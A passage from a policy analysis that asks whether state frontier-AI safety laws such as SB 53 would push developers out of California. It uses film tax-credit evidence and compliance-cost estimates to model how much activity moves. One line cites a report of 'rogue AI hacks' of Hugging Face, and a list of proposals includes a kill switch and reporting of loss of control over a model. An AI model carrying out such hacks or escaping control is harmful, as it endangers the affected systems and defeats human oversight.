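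After January 1, leaving California no longer helped, and the remaining billionaires could avoid the tax only by defeating it. Opponents spent $378 million, more than ten times what supporters spent, according to Hwang's *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (2026). In November, voters rejected the measure, Proposition 40, by 52.8 to 47.2 percent. According to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026), they also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Only another ballot measure can undo that ban. Before the result, the union had said it planned to try again in 2028.

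A proposed tax that never became law led some wealthy people to move their companies within months, but no frontier developer is known to have moved because of SB 53, which did take effect. The amount of money at stake explains part of the difference. The rest is because the tax would have depended on where a person lived on one date, while SB 53 applies regardless of where a company is based.

### Why developers' conduct so far is a weak test

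Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), dated September 18, describes the state's AI laws as proof that regulation and growth are compatible, and notes that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California. But SB 53 had been in force for less than nine months, and most of those companies must have chosen their location before it existed. The figure shows that California was a popular place to build an AI company, but it is little evidence of how the law affects where companies locate.

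SB 53 also requires much less than SB 1047, the bill that provoked the 2024 warnings. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, notes that the auditing laws Newsom signed in September 2026 do not require any developer to undergo an audit. SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow too. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the hack of Hugging Face did not meet the law's reporting threshold. A developer's decision to stay under SB 53 therefore doesn't show that it would have stayed under SB 1047.

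The laws that developers have lived with are the ones that survived their objections. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Colorado replaced its act before it took effect, and legislators weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying, as Winshell reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025). If legislators soften every bill that companies might really leave over, the threat to leave will have worked without anyone carrying it out, and the absence of departures would reflect legislators' choices more than companies' willingness to stay under strict rules.

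It is also early to measure any effect. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, and the New York and Illinois laws impose no duties until January 2027. Star scientists were slow to respond to state taxes, and research offices probably move no faster. The AI boom makes a small effect even harder to see, because a company that adds 400 people in San Francisco instead of 500 is still growing there. SB 53 also applies to every frontier developer at once, which leaves no comparison group like the one in California's film lottery.

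A harder test may be coming. The September order told state agencies to study several requirements:

- independent auditors working inside the large developers' laboratories
- outside verification of the safety documents that developers file
- a tested "kill switch" for frontier models
- a wider definition of reportable incidents that includes loss of control over a model

Governor Newsom's order on AI safety revives parts of a bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 would normally apply from January 2028.

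## An estimate of how much AI activity would move

The existing state AI safety laws are too new and too mild for developers' conduct to show what a costlier rule would do. A rough forecast can combine the film evidence on how readily projects move with estimates of what AI rules cost. It multiplies four quantities:

share of activity that moves = M × R × C × A

| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the main cases |
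|---|---|---|
| M | Share of the state's AI work that developers could do elsewhere | 30 percent |
| R | Percentage of that movable work that leaves for each 1 percent added to its cost | 5.6 |
| C | The rule's cost, as a percentage of the developer's spending | 1 |
| A | Fraction of that cost that a developer would avoid by moving | One tenth, or all of it |

Doubling any of the four doubles the answer, so a reader who thinks one value is wrong can correct the result directly.

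Nobody has measured M, and 30 percent is a judgement. The largest training sites are already outside California, so developers mostly have research and engineering staff there. Over a few years a developer could put new teams and second offices elsewhere, and 30 percent is probably a generous allowance for that.

### The response to each point of cost

The value of R comes from film. In the Legislative Analyst's Office's lottery study, credits came to about 12 percent of what finished projects spent in California ($447 million on $3.7 billion). Of the projects that were denied credits but still got made, up to 67 percent were made outside the state. Dividing 67 by 12 gives 5.6, so each 1 percent of cost moved at most 5.6 of every 100 projects.

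The estimate of R depends on the method. Larger projects were more likely to leave, and about 75 percent of the spending depended on the credit, which would make R about 6.2. But producers who were refused the credit were also considering places that offered subsidies. Qualified spending made up 59 percent of what these projects spent in California, so a rival state paying 30 percent of qualified spending was offering nearly 18 percent of the total. If that was the real difference in price, R falls to about 3.8. The lottery therefore supports a range of about 4 to 6, with 5.6 near the top. The projects in the lottery were also very mobile, since their producers had applied for a location subsidy.

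Across the whole industry, the effect looks far smaller. In 2025 the Legislative Analyst's Office estimated that credits raised the output of California's film industry by just under 3 percent. Projects with credits spent about $2.5 billion a year, and the state awarded about $272 million a year, or 11 percent of that spending. A credit of 11 percent that enlarges an industry by 3 percent suggests an R of only about 0.25.

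That figure is too low, because the state's yearly cap limited the credits to projects that made up less than 5 percent of an industry worth $54.4 billion. Nobody knows how the rest of the industry would have responded to the same offer. The Office attributed about $1.5 billion of yearly output to the credit, or $5.50 for each dollar awarded, which is close to the lottery result. The two results aren't independent, since the Office relied partly on its own lottery study to decide how much of the spending was new. R for the film industry as a whole must lie between 0.25 and about 6.

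Wilson's study of research spending offers a check from outside film. It estimates that a state loses about 2.5 percent of its company research for each 1 percent increase in the cost of doing it there. That figure covers all company research, movable or not, so the comparable film-based figure is M times R, or 1.7 percent. Using Wilson's estimate instead would raise the results below by half.

### What the rules cost a developer

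The best view of a large developer's spending comes from Anthropic, which filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the first half of 2026. That implies operating costs of about $17 billion, or $34 billion a year at that pace. A rule that raised those costs by 1 percent would cost Anthropic $340 million a year. This estimate leaves out the net loss of $80.7 billion reported by Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, because most of that loss came from revaluing financing instruments and has little to do with the cost of running the company.

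Published estimates of compliance costs are much lower than that. The most detailed is *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit. It estimated the cost of the European Parliament's proposed duties on general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. Developers would have had to evaluate each model's risks with outside experts, document the model and run a quality management system. Those duties overlap with the state laws but go further than SB 53.

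| Cost per model (euros) | Model trained with 10^24 operations | Model trained with 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Extra internal evaluations | 362,500 | 644,000 |
| External evaluations | 101,000 | 410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | 360,000 | 360,000 |
| Total | 824,000 | 1,414,000 |
| Investment needed to build the model | 61 million | 1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.07% |

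The internal figure assumes five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for three months, or longer for larger models. The percentages depend heavily on the investment figure, which includes buying the chips. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, an article on using AI to do compliance work, training a model with 10^26 operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. The same €1.4 million is about 1.5 percent of that cost. A developer uses its chips for many models and has many other expenses, so its total yearly spending is a better base than either figure.

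The Future Society wanted stricter rules, so it had a reason to estimate low compliance costs. But the figures from Will Rinehart, a critic of state AI laws at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, are no higher. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he asked leading language models to read a draft of the RAISE Act and estimate the hours of work needed to comply. The estimates were 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and 280 to 1,600 for each later year. The draft required regular outside audits and banned the release of unreasonably risky models, and the amended law does neither. Asking chatbots is a crude method, as the wide ranges show, but even 2,810 hours at $395 an hour, the highest market rate he cites elsewhere, comes to about $1.1 million.

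Official estimates of paperwork are no more reliable. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart 2025) examines a federal rule proposed in 2024 that would have made frontier developers report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected this to take 5,000 hours a year across as many as 15 companies, or about 333 hours each. Three business groups objected that this was far too low, and the chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. The paper also cites a 2018 review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that found one agency had underestimated a paperwork burden by as much as $270 million. An official figure could therefore be several times too low, but a cost several times higher would still be tiny compared with $34 billion.

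Developers will also pay fees for New York's new oversight office, though the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* gives no amount. For comparison, a board that California considered creating to oversee children's chatbots would have cost $7.5 million to $15 million a year. If New York's office cost $15 million a year and five developers split that equally, each would pay $3 million a year.

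A deliberately high bill for a large developer can be put together from these figures:

- The Future Society's €1.4 million for each of ten models a year, or roughly $16 million.
- Paperwork at Rinehart's highest figure, $1.1 million.
- The yearly Illinois audit at $500,000, the price that bettors in 2024 expected an audit under SB 1047 to stay below.
- $3 million for New York's office.

The total is about $21 million, or 0.06 percent of Anthropic's yearly spending. The added cost is probably lower, because developers were already doing some of this work. When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

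Complying with the same duties takes a larger share of a smaller developer's spending. Suppose a company spends as much as it earns, releases two models a year and pays $3 million to comply. The cost would be 0.6 percent of its spending at $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heavier duties, and 3 percent at $100 million. According to a California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. The change spared the companies for which C would have been highest.

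### Worked cases

Suppose 1,000 people do AI work in a state, developers could do the work of 300 of them elsewhere, and a new rule adds 1 percent to costs. If those 300 jobs responded to costs as strongly as film work does, and moving them avoided the whole added cost, 5.6 percent of them would leave. That is about 17 jobs, or 1.7 percent of the 1,000. If moving avoided only a tenth of the added cost, fewer than two jobs would leave, or 0.17 percent of the 1,000.

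The table repeats the calculation for a rule that costs one-tenth as much and for one that costs ten times as much. The figures are illustrative and hold M at 30 percent and R at 5.6.

| Rule's cost as a share of spending | Activity that moves if moving avoids a tenth of the cost | Activity that moves if moving avoids all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.017% | 0.17% |
| 1% | 0.17% | 1.7% |
| 10% | 1.7% | 17% |

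A large developer under the current laws belongs in the top row, because even the deliberately high estimate of compliance costs was less than 0.1 percent of spending. It belongs in the column for a tenth because the laws mostly apply based on where a developer's customers are, so moving would remove only a few duties, such as those on unreleased models. For a developer with 5,000 employees in California, the estimate is that less than one job would move.

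One percent is already a heavy burden for a single law. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* cites a study that found an average firm spends 1.34 percent of its labour costs on all its regulatory work, and labour is only part of a developer's spending. The 1 percent row therefore suits a much stricter rule or a small developer.

A rule can add costs near 10 percent when it changes the product itself. The same article cites estimates that safety requirements add 23 percent to the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41 percent to the cost of steel. For AI, *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) collects high-end estimates that the EU's AI Act could add as much as 17 percent to the cost of developing an affected system, or cost up to €400,000. Those figures concern AI systems in general, many of which are cheap to build. A €400,000 bill is about 17 percent of a €2.4 million project but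 a negligible share of a frontier developer's costs.

Only the bottom right cell, 17 percent, resembles the "substantial portions" of the industry that opponents of SB 1047 expected to lose. That result requires a rule that costs a developer like Anthropic $3.4 billion a year and stops applying as soon as the developer leaves.

### A response that is not proportional

Multiplying R by C assumes that a 1 percent cost moves a twelfth as many projects as a 12 percent cost. The lottery measured the response at only one cost, so the response to smaller costs is a guess. Suppose instead that each extra 1 percent drove out the same fraction of the projects still in the state. Losing 67 percent at a cost of 12 percent would then mean losing 8.8 percent at a cost of 1 percent, rather than 5.6 percent, and the 1.7 percent in the table would become 2.6 percent.

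Producers might instead ignore any difference below 3 percent, because scouting a new location and flying out the crew would cost as much as they saved. A 1 percent difference would then move nothing. This seems to describe an established laboratory better, since it has to pay to relocate its staff before it saves anything. A developer choosing where to open its next office doesn't have to pay for relocation, and its choice is closer to a producer's.

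The straight line certainly fails at high costs. At 18 percent the formula would move more than all of the movable work.

### Subsidies and rules are not mirror images

A accounts for the possibility that a developer would still bear a rule's cost after leaving. The formula has no term for companies responding differently to rules than to money, and we cannot test for this using the film record.

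*State regulation, jobs, and wages* (McLaughlin 2026) provides some evidence on rules themselves. It summarises a study by McLaughlin and James Bailey of 87 industries between 2016 and 2024, which compared changes in the number of restrictions each state placed on each industry with employment growth the following year. Doubling the restrictions was associated with 8.8 percent lower employment growth. Cutting them by a quarter was associated with 4.4 percent higher growth, or about 10,000 extra jobs in the average state over the period. The average state has roughly three million jobs, so that is a gain of about a third of 1 percent.

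This is evidence that the effects are small, but AI may be a special case. Few rules apply specifically to frontier developers, so one new law could double their number. McLaughlin warns that his percentages describe growth, not the number of jobs. If they are proportional changes in the growth rate, an industry growing 20 percent a year would grow about 18 percent a year after its restrictions doubled. His study is correlational, and states may add rules for reasons that themselves affect employment. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which fights regulation in court, published the study.

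McLaughlin's figures also include jobs that employers cut or never created, whereas the formula counts only moves. Rules can eliminate work without moving it elsewhere. For example, about a third of the apps on Google's app store disappeared after the European Union's privacy law took effect, according to a working paper cited in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*. Their developers had little to gain by relocating, because the law applies to apps with European users wherever the developer is based. A state worried about its tax revenue would care about such losses as much as departures, and would have to add them to the estimate.

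### Liability and delay

The costs of audits and paperwork are easy to express as a percentage of spending, and so are fines under the present laws, because they are capped. SB 53 scales its penalties to the severity of the violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025), but even a hundred maximum penalties in one year would cost Anthropic only 0.3 percent of its spending. The original version of the RAISE Act had harsher penalties, which Rinehart described as 5 percent of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 15 percent after that, or $5 million and $15 million for a $100 million model. The amended law's caps are much lower.

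Liability for a disaster is different because it is rare and could be ruinous. Suppose a law gave a developer a one in 1,000 chance each year of owing $50 billion. On average that costs $50 million a year, about 0.15 percent of Anthropic's spending. But a company that could not survive the judgement might pay many times that to avoid the risk, and its true C would be higher by the same multiple.

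Delaying a model's release can cost more than the paperwork. Anthropic took in about $2.7 billion a month in the first half of 2026. If a new model would have raised its revenue by 10 percent, holding it back for a month would cost about $270 million, or 0.8 percent of a year's spending. That is about thirteen times the $21 million compliance bill. A six-month wait would cost about 4.8 percent, and 8 percent of activity would move under the formula if developers could avoid the wait by leaving. None of the three state laws imposes a waiting period.

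*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* predicts that AI agents will take over many evaluations, reports and filings, which would lower C. But better AI tools won't remove the cost of a legally required six-month wait, because it would still last six months.

### Losses over decades

The table shows a one-time move of AI activity in response to a new cost, but opponents of state AI laws fear that each departure makes the next more likely. A simple way to allow for this is to let the same share leave every year.

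| Share of remaining activity that leaves each year | Total lost after 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0.017% | 0.3% |
| 0.17% | 3% |
| 1.7% | 29% |

California's share of American film production jobs fell from 54 to 46 percent over 13 years, a loss of about 1.2 percent of that share a year, and rival states' subsidies account for only part of it. To match that rate of loss on its own, an AI law would need to impose a cost close to 1 percent, almost all of it avoidable by leaving, and cause a new wave of departures every year.

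C is also unlikely to stay fixed for 20 years. Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026. If compliance costs stayed at $21 million while a budget grew that fast, their share of the budget would fall quickly. But legislatures can add duties just as quickly, and a slump in AI investment would push the share back up.

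## Features of a rule that invite or prevent avoidance

In the worked cases, ten times as much work left when moving avoided a rule's whole cost as when it avoided a tenth of it. Legislators have more control over the share of the cost that moving avoids than over how mobile the work is, because that share depends on how they write the rule. States have written and rewritten film credits since the 1990s, and the results show which kinds of wording producers can get around.

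### What the duty attaches to

A company avoids a rule by changing the fact that brings it under the rule, so the easier that fact is to change, the easier the rule is to avoid. Film credits follow spending, and producers can spend different parts of one budget in different places. *California's Film and Television Tax Credit Program* (Cooper, Sedgwick and Mitra, 2014) describes how the patchwork of incentives split productions up, with preparation in one state, filming in several places and post-production abroad. *Staying in Hollywood and the Big Apple*, a law review article by Xu, mentions a digital design firm that left White Plains, New York, for Greenwich, Connecticut, after Connecticut introduced a credit. The firm moved only ten miles, so film crews working in New York could visit it as easily as before.

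A developer can detach a training run from the rest of its business in the same way. Josephson gives two older examples of rules that fail because what they regulate can move. Companies ship hazardous waste out of the European Union to countries with laxer enforcement, and shipowners register their ships wherever the rules suit them. Rules on where a company trains a model have the same weakness, and he cites research on training a single model across chips in many data centres. If a developer did 95 percent of a run in Nevada and 5 percent in California, a law on models "trained in California" would have to specify whether 5 percent was enough.

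An office is expensive to move because people have to move with it. The cost of moving a test site depends on the equipment. Uber trucked its self-driving cars to Arizona and left its engineers in San Francisco, but a chemical plant could not move so quickly. Sales are the hardest to move, because a developer that leaves a market loses its customers there.

### What a move has to carry

A producer couldn't get a film credit in California or New York just by renting an office there. California's first programme required at least 75 percent of all production spending to be in the state, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. New York required a similar share of a film's studio spending to go to in-state facilities that each had a sound stage of at least 7,000 square feet.

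The rule still let a production spend more than a quarter of its budget outside California. The California Film Commission's *Progress Report* (2019) explains that a production could qualify either by spending 75 percent of its budget in the state or by doing 75 percent of its main filming days there. A $10 million film that paid $4 million to a visual effects company in Canada would fail the spending test but could qualify on filming days.

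Safety laws usually set no minimum for how much of its business a company must move when it leaves. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees, all in San Francisco, and moving each one costs $50,000. If a law applied only to companies with headquarters in California, the developer could avoid it by moving 30 executives to Austin for $1.5 million and leaving everyone else in San Francisco. Several companies that left California in recent years did much the same. If the law applied to any company with more than a quarter of its staff in the state, the developer would have to move 750 people, for $37.5 million. If it applied to any company with even one employee there, the developer would have to move everyone, for $50 million.

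An office trigger with a low minimum is therefore hard to escape, but unlike a sales trigger, it would give companies outside California a reason never to hire anyone there. The state would miss out on those jobs, and a count of departures would not include them.

A minimum also matters to the state that a company moves to. According to Luminate, New Mexico lets companies draw on an uncapped fund if they buy a production facility or lease one for ten years, and New Jersey gives larger credits to companies that keep long-term facilities there. A state that attracts a developer with lighter rules alone has no long-term commitment to enforce and may gain little more than a registered address.

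### Size thresholds

A threshold can give those just above it a reason to shrink and those below it a reason to stay small. California's first programme excluded feature films with budgets above $75 million. If 60 percent of a $75 million film's budget qualified for the 20 percent credit, the producer received $9 million. The producer of a $76 million film received nothing, and could gain $9 million by cutting $1 million from the budget. From 2015 the state admitted films of any size but paid the credit only on the first $100 million of qualified spending. Larger films then kept the credit, so it no longer gave producers a reason to keep budgets small.

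Most of the excluded films were shot elsewhere. Cooper and colleagues counted 41 live-action features with budgets above $75 million in the 2012–13 fiscal year, and 75 percent of them, about 31, were shot entirely outside California. That alone doesn't prove the limit drove them out, because 58 to 67 percent of the smaller projects that were refused a credit also left. After California removed the limit, 12 big-budget films came in four years and spent $1.5 billion there. That is three films a year, about a tenth of the 31 that had filmed elsewhere in a single year. The size of the fund was part of the reason so few came. The state set aside $115.5 million a year for studio films, and a very large one could claim $20 million, so six such films would have used up a year's money.

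Xu found that, under the rules for television, the producer of a half-hour comedy could qualify by filming one season in another state first. A new series had to have episodes of at least 40 minutes, which excluded most comedies, but a series relocating from another state could have episodes of any length.

The AI laws use two thresholds, the computing used to train a model and the developer's yearly revenue. Together they exempt nearly all start-ups, the companies freest to choose a location. The revenue threshold creates a much weaker incentive for avoidance than the film budget limit did. If crossing $500 million costs a developer $3 million a year, as in the earlier example, the developer might delay signing a contract until January, but it wouldn't give up much growth to stay below the threshold. The increase in requirements is also small, because smaller frontier developers already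 have to report on each new model.

The computing threshold is easier to get under without moving. A developer that finds a more efficient training method can build an equally capable model with fewer operations, and it may do so for commercial reasons alone. The Carnegie Endowment reports that critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed threshold could cover routine models while missing smaller ones with worrying capabilities. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. That limits avoidance, but it also means a company can't be sure that a model outside the law this year will stay outside it.

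### One-off and recurring costs

Button found that television series responded more than films to incentives, probably because moving a production has a fixed cost and a series has longer to recover it.

California's film tax credit gave a relocating series 25 percent of its qualified spending in its first season in the state and 20 percent after that. The seven relocating series that completed production under the first programme had about $22 million of qualified spending each, so the higher first-season rate gave each about $1.1 million toward the cost of moving. Under the expanded programme, the California Film Commission counted 16 series that relocated from seven other states, Vancouver and Ireland, and put their spending in California at more than $1.6 billion.

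Xu worried that a series could leave and come back to collect the higher rate twice. A series that stayed for three seasons would receive an average credit of 21.7 percent, whereas one that spent the middle season in a neighbouring state would receive 25 percent for both of its Californian seasons. The first programme prevented this by giving the higher rate only to series that had never filmed in California. But the gain from returning is about $1.1 million on an average season, and the producer has to pay for two moves, so the trick makes sense only if moving is very cheap or the neighbouring state also pays a good credit.

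An AI developer that already rents computers in several states can move a training run between them cheaply. It can choose a new location for each run, as a producer can for each film. If several states exempted newcomers from training rules for their first year, developers could rotate their runs among those states.

A research office is more like a television series, because a company pays once to move it and then saves every year. A recurring duty, such as an annual audit, could therefore become a reason to move over time, but a one-time registration could not, since moving afterwards would not recover the cost. Audit costs under present laws are still too small for this to matter much. Twenty years of audits at $500,000 each would cost $10 million, less than the $25 million it would cost to move 500 engineers.

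### Predictability

California gave returning series first claim on each year's credits. The Legislative Analyst's Office understood that the rule was meant to help producers plan their budgets, and that without it some series might have moved to a state that offered more certainty. *House of Cards* had no such assurance in Maryland. But the rule left little money for new applicants, so when California redesigned the programme, it gave each type of production its own share of the fund.

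Developers face the same problem when they decide where to sign a ten-year lease. Suppose a state's law costs a developer $2 million a year, but the developer thinks there is a one in ten chance that the state will replace it with a law costing $100 million a year. The expected annual cost is $11.8 million, nearly six times the current cost. A mild law can therefore deter a company that thinks a harsh one might replace it.

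AI changes too quickly for legislators to promise to leave a safety rule alone for ten years. SB 53 partly avoids this problem by requiring each developer to write its own framework and revise it annually, so the documents change while the legal duty stays the same. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, supports mandatory transparency as a starting point because prescriptive rules can't keep pace with the technology. The computing threshold lacks this flexibility, so legislators must either let it become obsolete or change it so often that companies can't rely on it.

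### Whether states compete downward

States competing for film production raised their subsidies in response to one another. New York introduced a 10 percent credit in 2004. When applications fell 78 percent in the year to July 2007, the state's film office blamed aggressive new programmes in Connecticut, Rhode Island, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, as well as uncertainty about a writers' strike. The legislature raised the rate to 30 percent in 2008 and increased yearly funding from $60 million to $420 million by 2010.

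Some states withdrew. Iowa ended its programme in 2010 after an audit found millions of dollars in improper payments. But Thom (2016) found that the more a state had already spent, the less likely it was to stop, and that most of the states that ended their programmes had spent very little. He suggested several reasons:

- Politicians don't like to admit mistakes.
- The companies and workers who benefit speak up, while the cost is spread thinly over millions of taxpayers.
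- The officials who run a programme want to keep their jobs.

In 2016 the Legislative Analyst's Office suggested that California might reduce or end its film credit if other states kept cutting back their incentives. California expanded the credit instead, and the rate now reaches 40 percent for some spending, according to CounselStack's *§ 23698.1*. Illinois and Texas also increased their incentives in 2025, and Iowa brought its programme back.

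The AI laws have not followed this pattern so far, since New York and Illinois copied much of California's law. OpenAI has endorsed the shared approach as the basis for a national standard and calls the process "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

New York and Colorado both weakened laws they had already passed, as states competing to keep companies might. But Illinois then adopted a stricter law than California's or New York's, which is hard to explain if states were competing to have the lightest rules.

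Texas is the obvious candidate to compete on light regulation. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, mainly prohibits certain intentional misuses of AI and lets companies test products under a supervised programme that suspends some state rules. But Texas can offer frontier developers only limited relief, because it can't exempt them from the duties California imposes for serving Californian customers.

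States are more likely to compete over rules that apply to a physical site, as they did over Uber's test cars. If a state regulated training runs by where they took place, neighbouring states could try to attract developers with looser rules, much as states have used subsidies to compete for film productions.

Thom's account of why subsidies survive may also apply to safety rules. Illinois will soon have auditors whose income depends on the audit requirement, and developers that have already paid to comply may want their rivals to face the same costs. Both groups would have reasons to oppose repeal. But Thom also found that each percentage-point rise in unemployment made a state 24 percent more likely to adopt a film incentive, so a slump in technology jobs might make legislators more willing to weaken AI rules.

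### Benefits offered alongside duties

A state can also offset the cost of a rule by offering something available only to companies located there. SB 53 includes a plan for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster. According to a California Legislature analysis, the law sets up a consortium to design it, but only once legislators provide the money.

CalCompute would do little to offset the duties in the same law, because the companies that would value it don't have to comply with them. At the $13.3 million per megawatt that Digital Realty quoted for a data centre, $100 million would buy about 7.5 megawatts. Anthropic uses a site in Indiana with more than 1,000. A public cluster could help university researchers and founders who can't afford much computing, so it might influence where a new company opens.

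Film bonuses suggest that modest benefits have modest effects. California added five percentage points to its film credit for filming outside the Los Angeles area. In the programme's first four years, productions spent more than $130 million in 19 counties beyond Los Angeles, about 1.5 percent of the nearly $8.4 billion in spending expected statewide. Some of those productions would have filmed there without the bonus.

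### The cost of a wide legal trigger

A law that covers anyone who sells in the state removes most of the gain from moving, but developers can still withhold the product or challenge the law in court.

Withholding a product from a state makes sense only where the state's law costs the developer more than its market is worth, so small states are the most exposed to withholding. The table extends the earlier example of a developer with $10 billion of American sales, dividing those sales among the states by population.

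| State | Approximate share of US population | Yearly sales at stake |
|---|---|---|
| California | 11.5% | $1.15 billion |
| New York | 5.8% | $580 million |
| Illinois | 3.7% | $370 million |
| Vermont | 0.2% | $19 million |

If Vermont alone imposed a duty that cost a developer $25 million a year, the developer would save money by leaving the state's market. California could impose the same duty with little risk of the developer leaving. A small state can reduce that risk by copying a law that developers already follow, because complying would then add almost no cost.

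The type of duty matters too. If a state required a six-month wait before a model could be sold there, developers would probably release it elsewhere first, as they have done with some products in the European Union. If the wait instead applied to every model from a company with an office in the state, it would delay sales everywhere and give developers a strong reason to move. Legislators who want to regulate releases therefore have to accept either late products or the risk that developers leave.

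A wide trigger is also easier to attack in court. The accounting firm KPMG (2026) warns that challenges under the president's December 2025 order could still threaten some state AI laws, and that the option to comply through federal rules instead may not remove that risk.

Duties on unreleased models are the hardest to impose through a rule that applies only to developers who sell in the state. Josephson, summarising the legal scholar Anu Bradford, writes that the European Union can easily refuse entry to a product that breaks its rules but has little power over conduct abroad that never involves its market. California could make reports on internal models a condition of selling any model in the state. Developers could not then escape the reports by moving their engineers, but a court would have more reason to ask whether the state was regulating work done entirely in Texas. New York's wording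 is narrower, so it is easier to defend in court but also easier to avoid.
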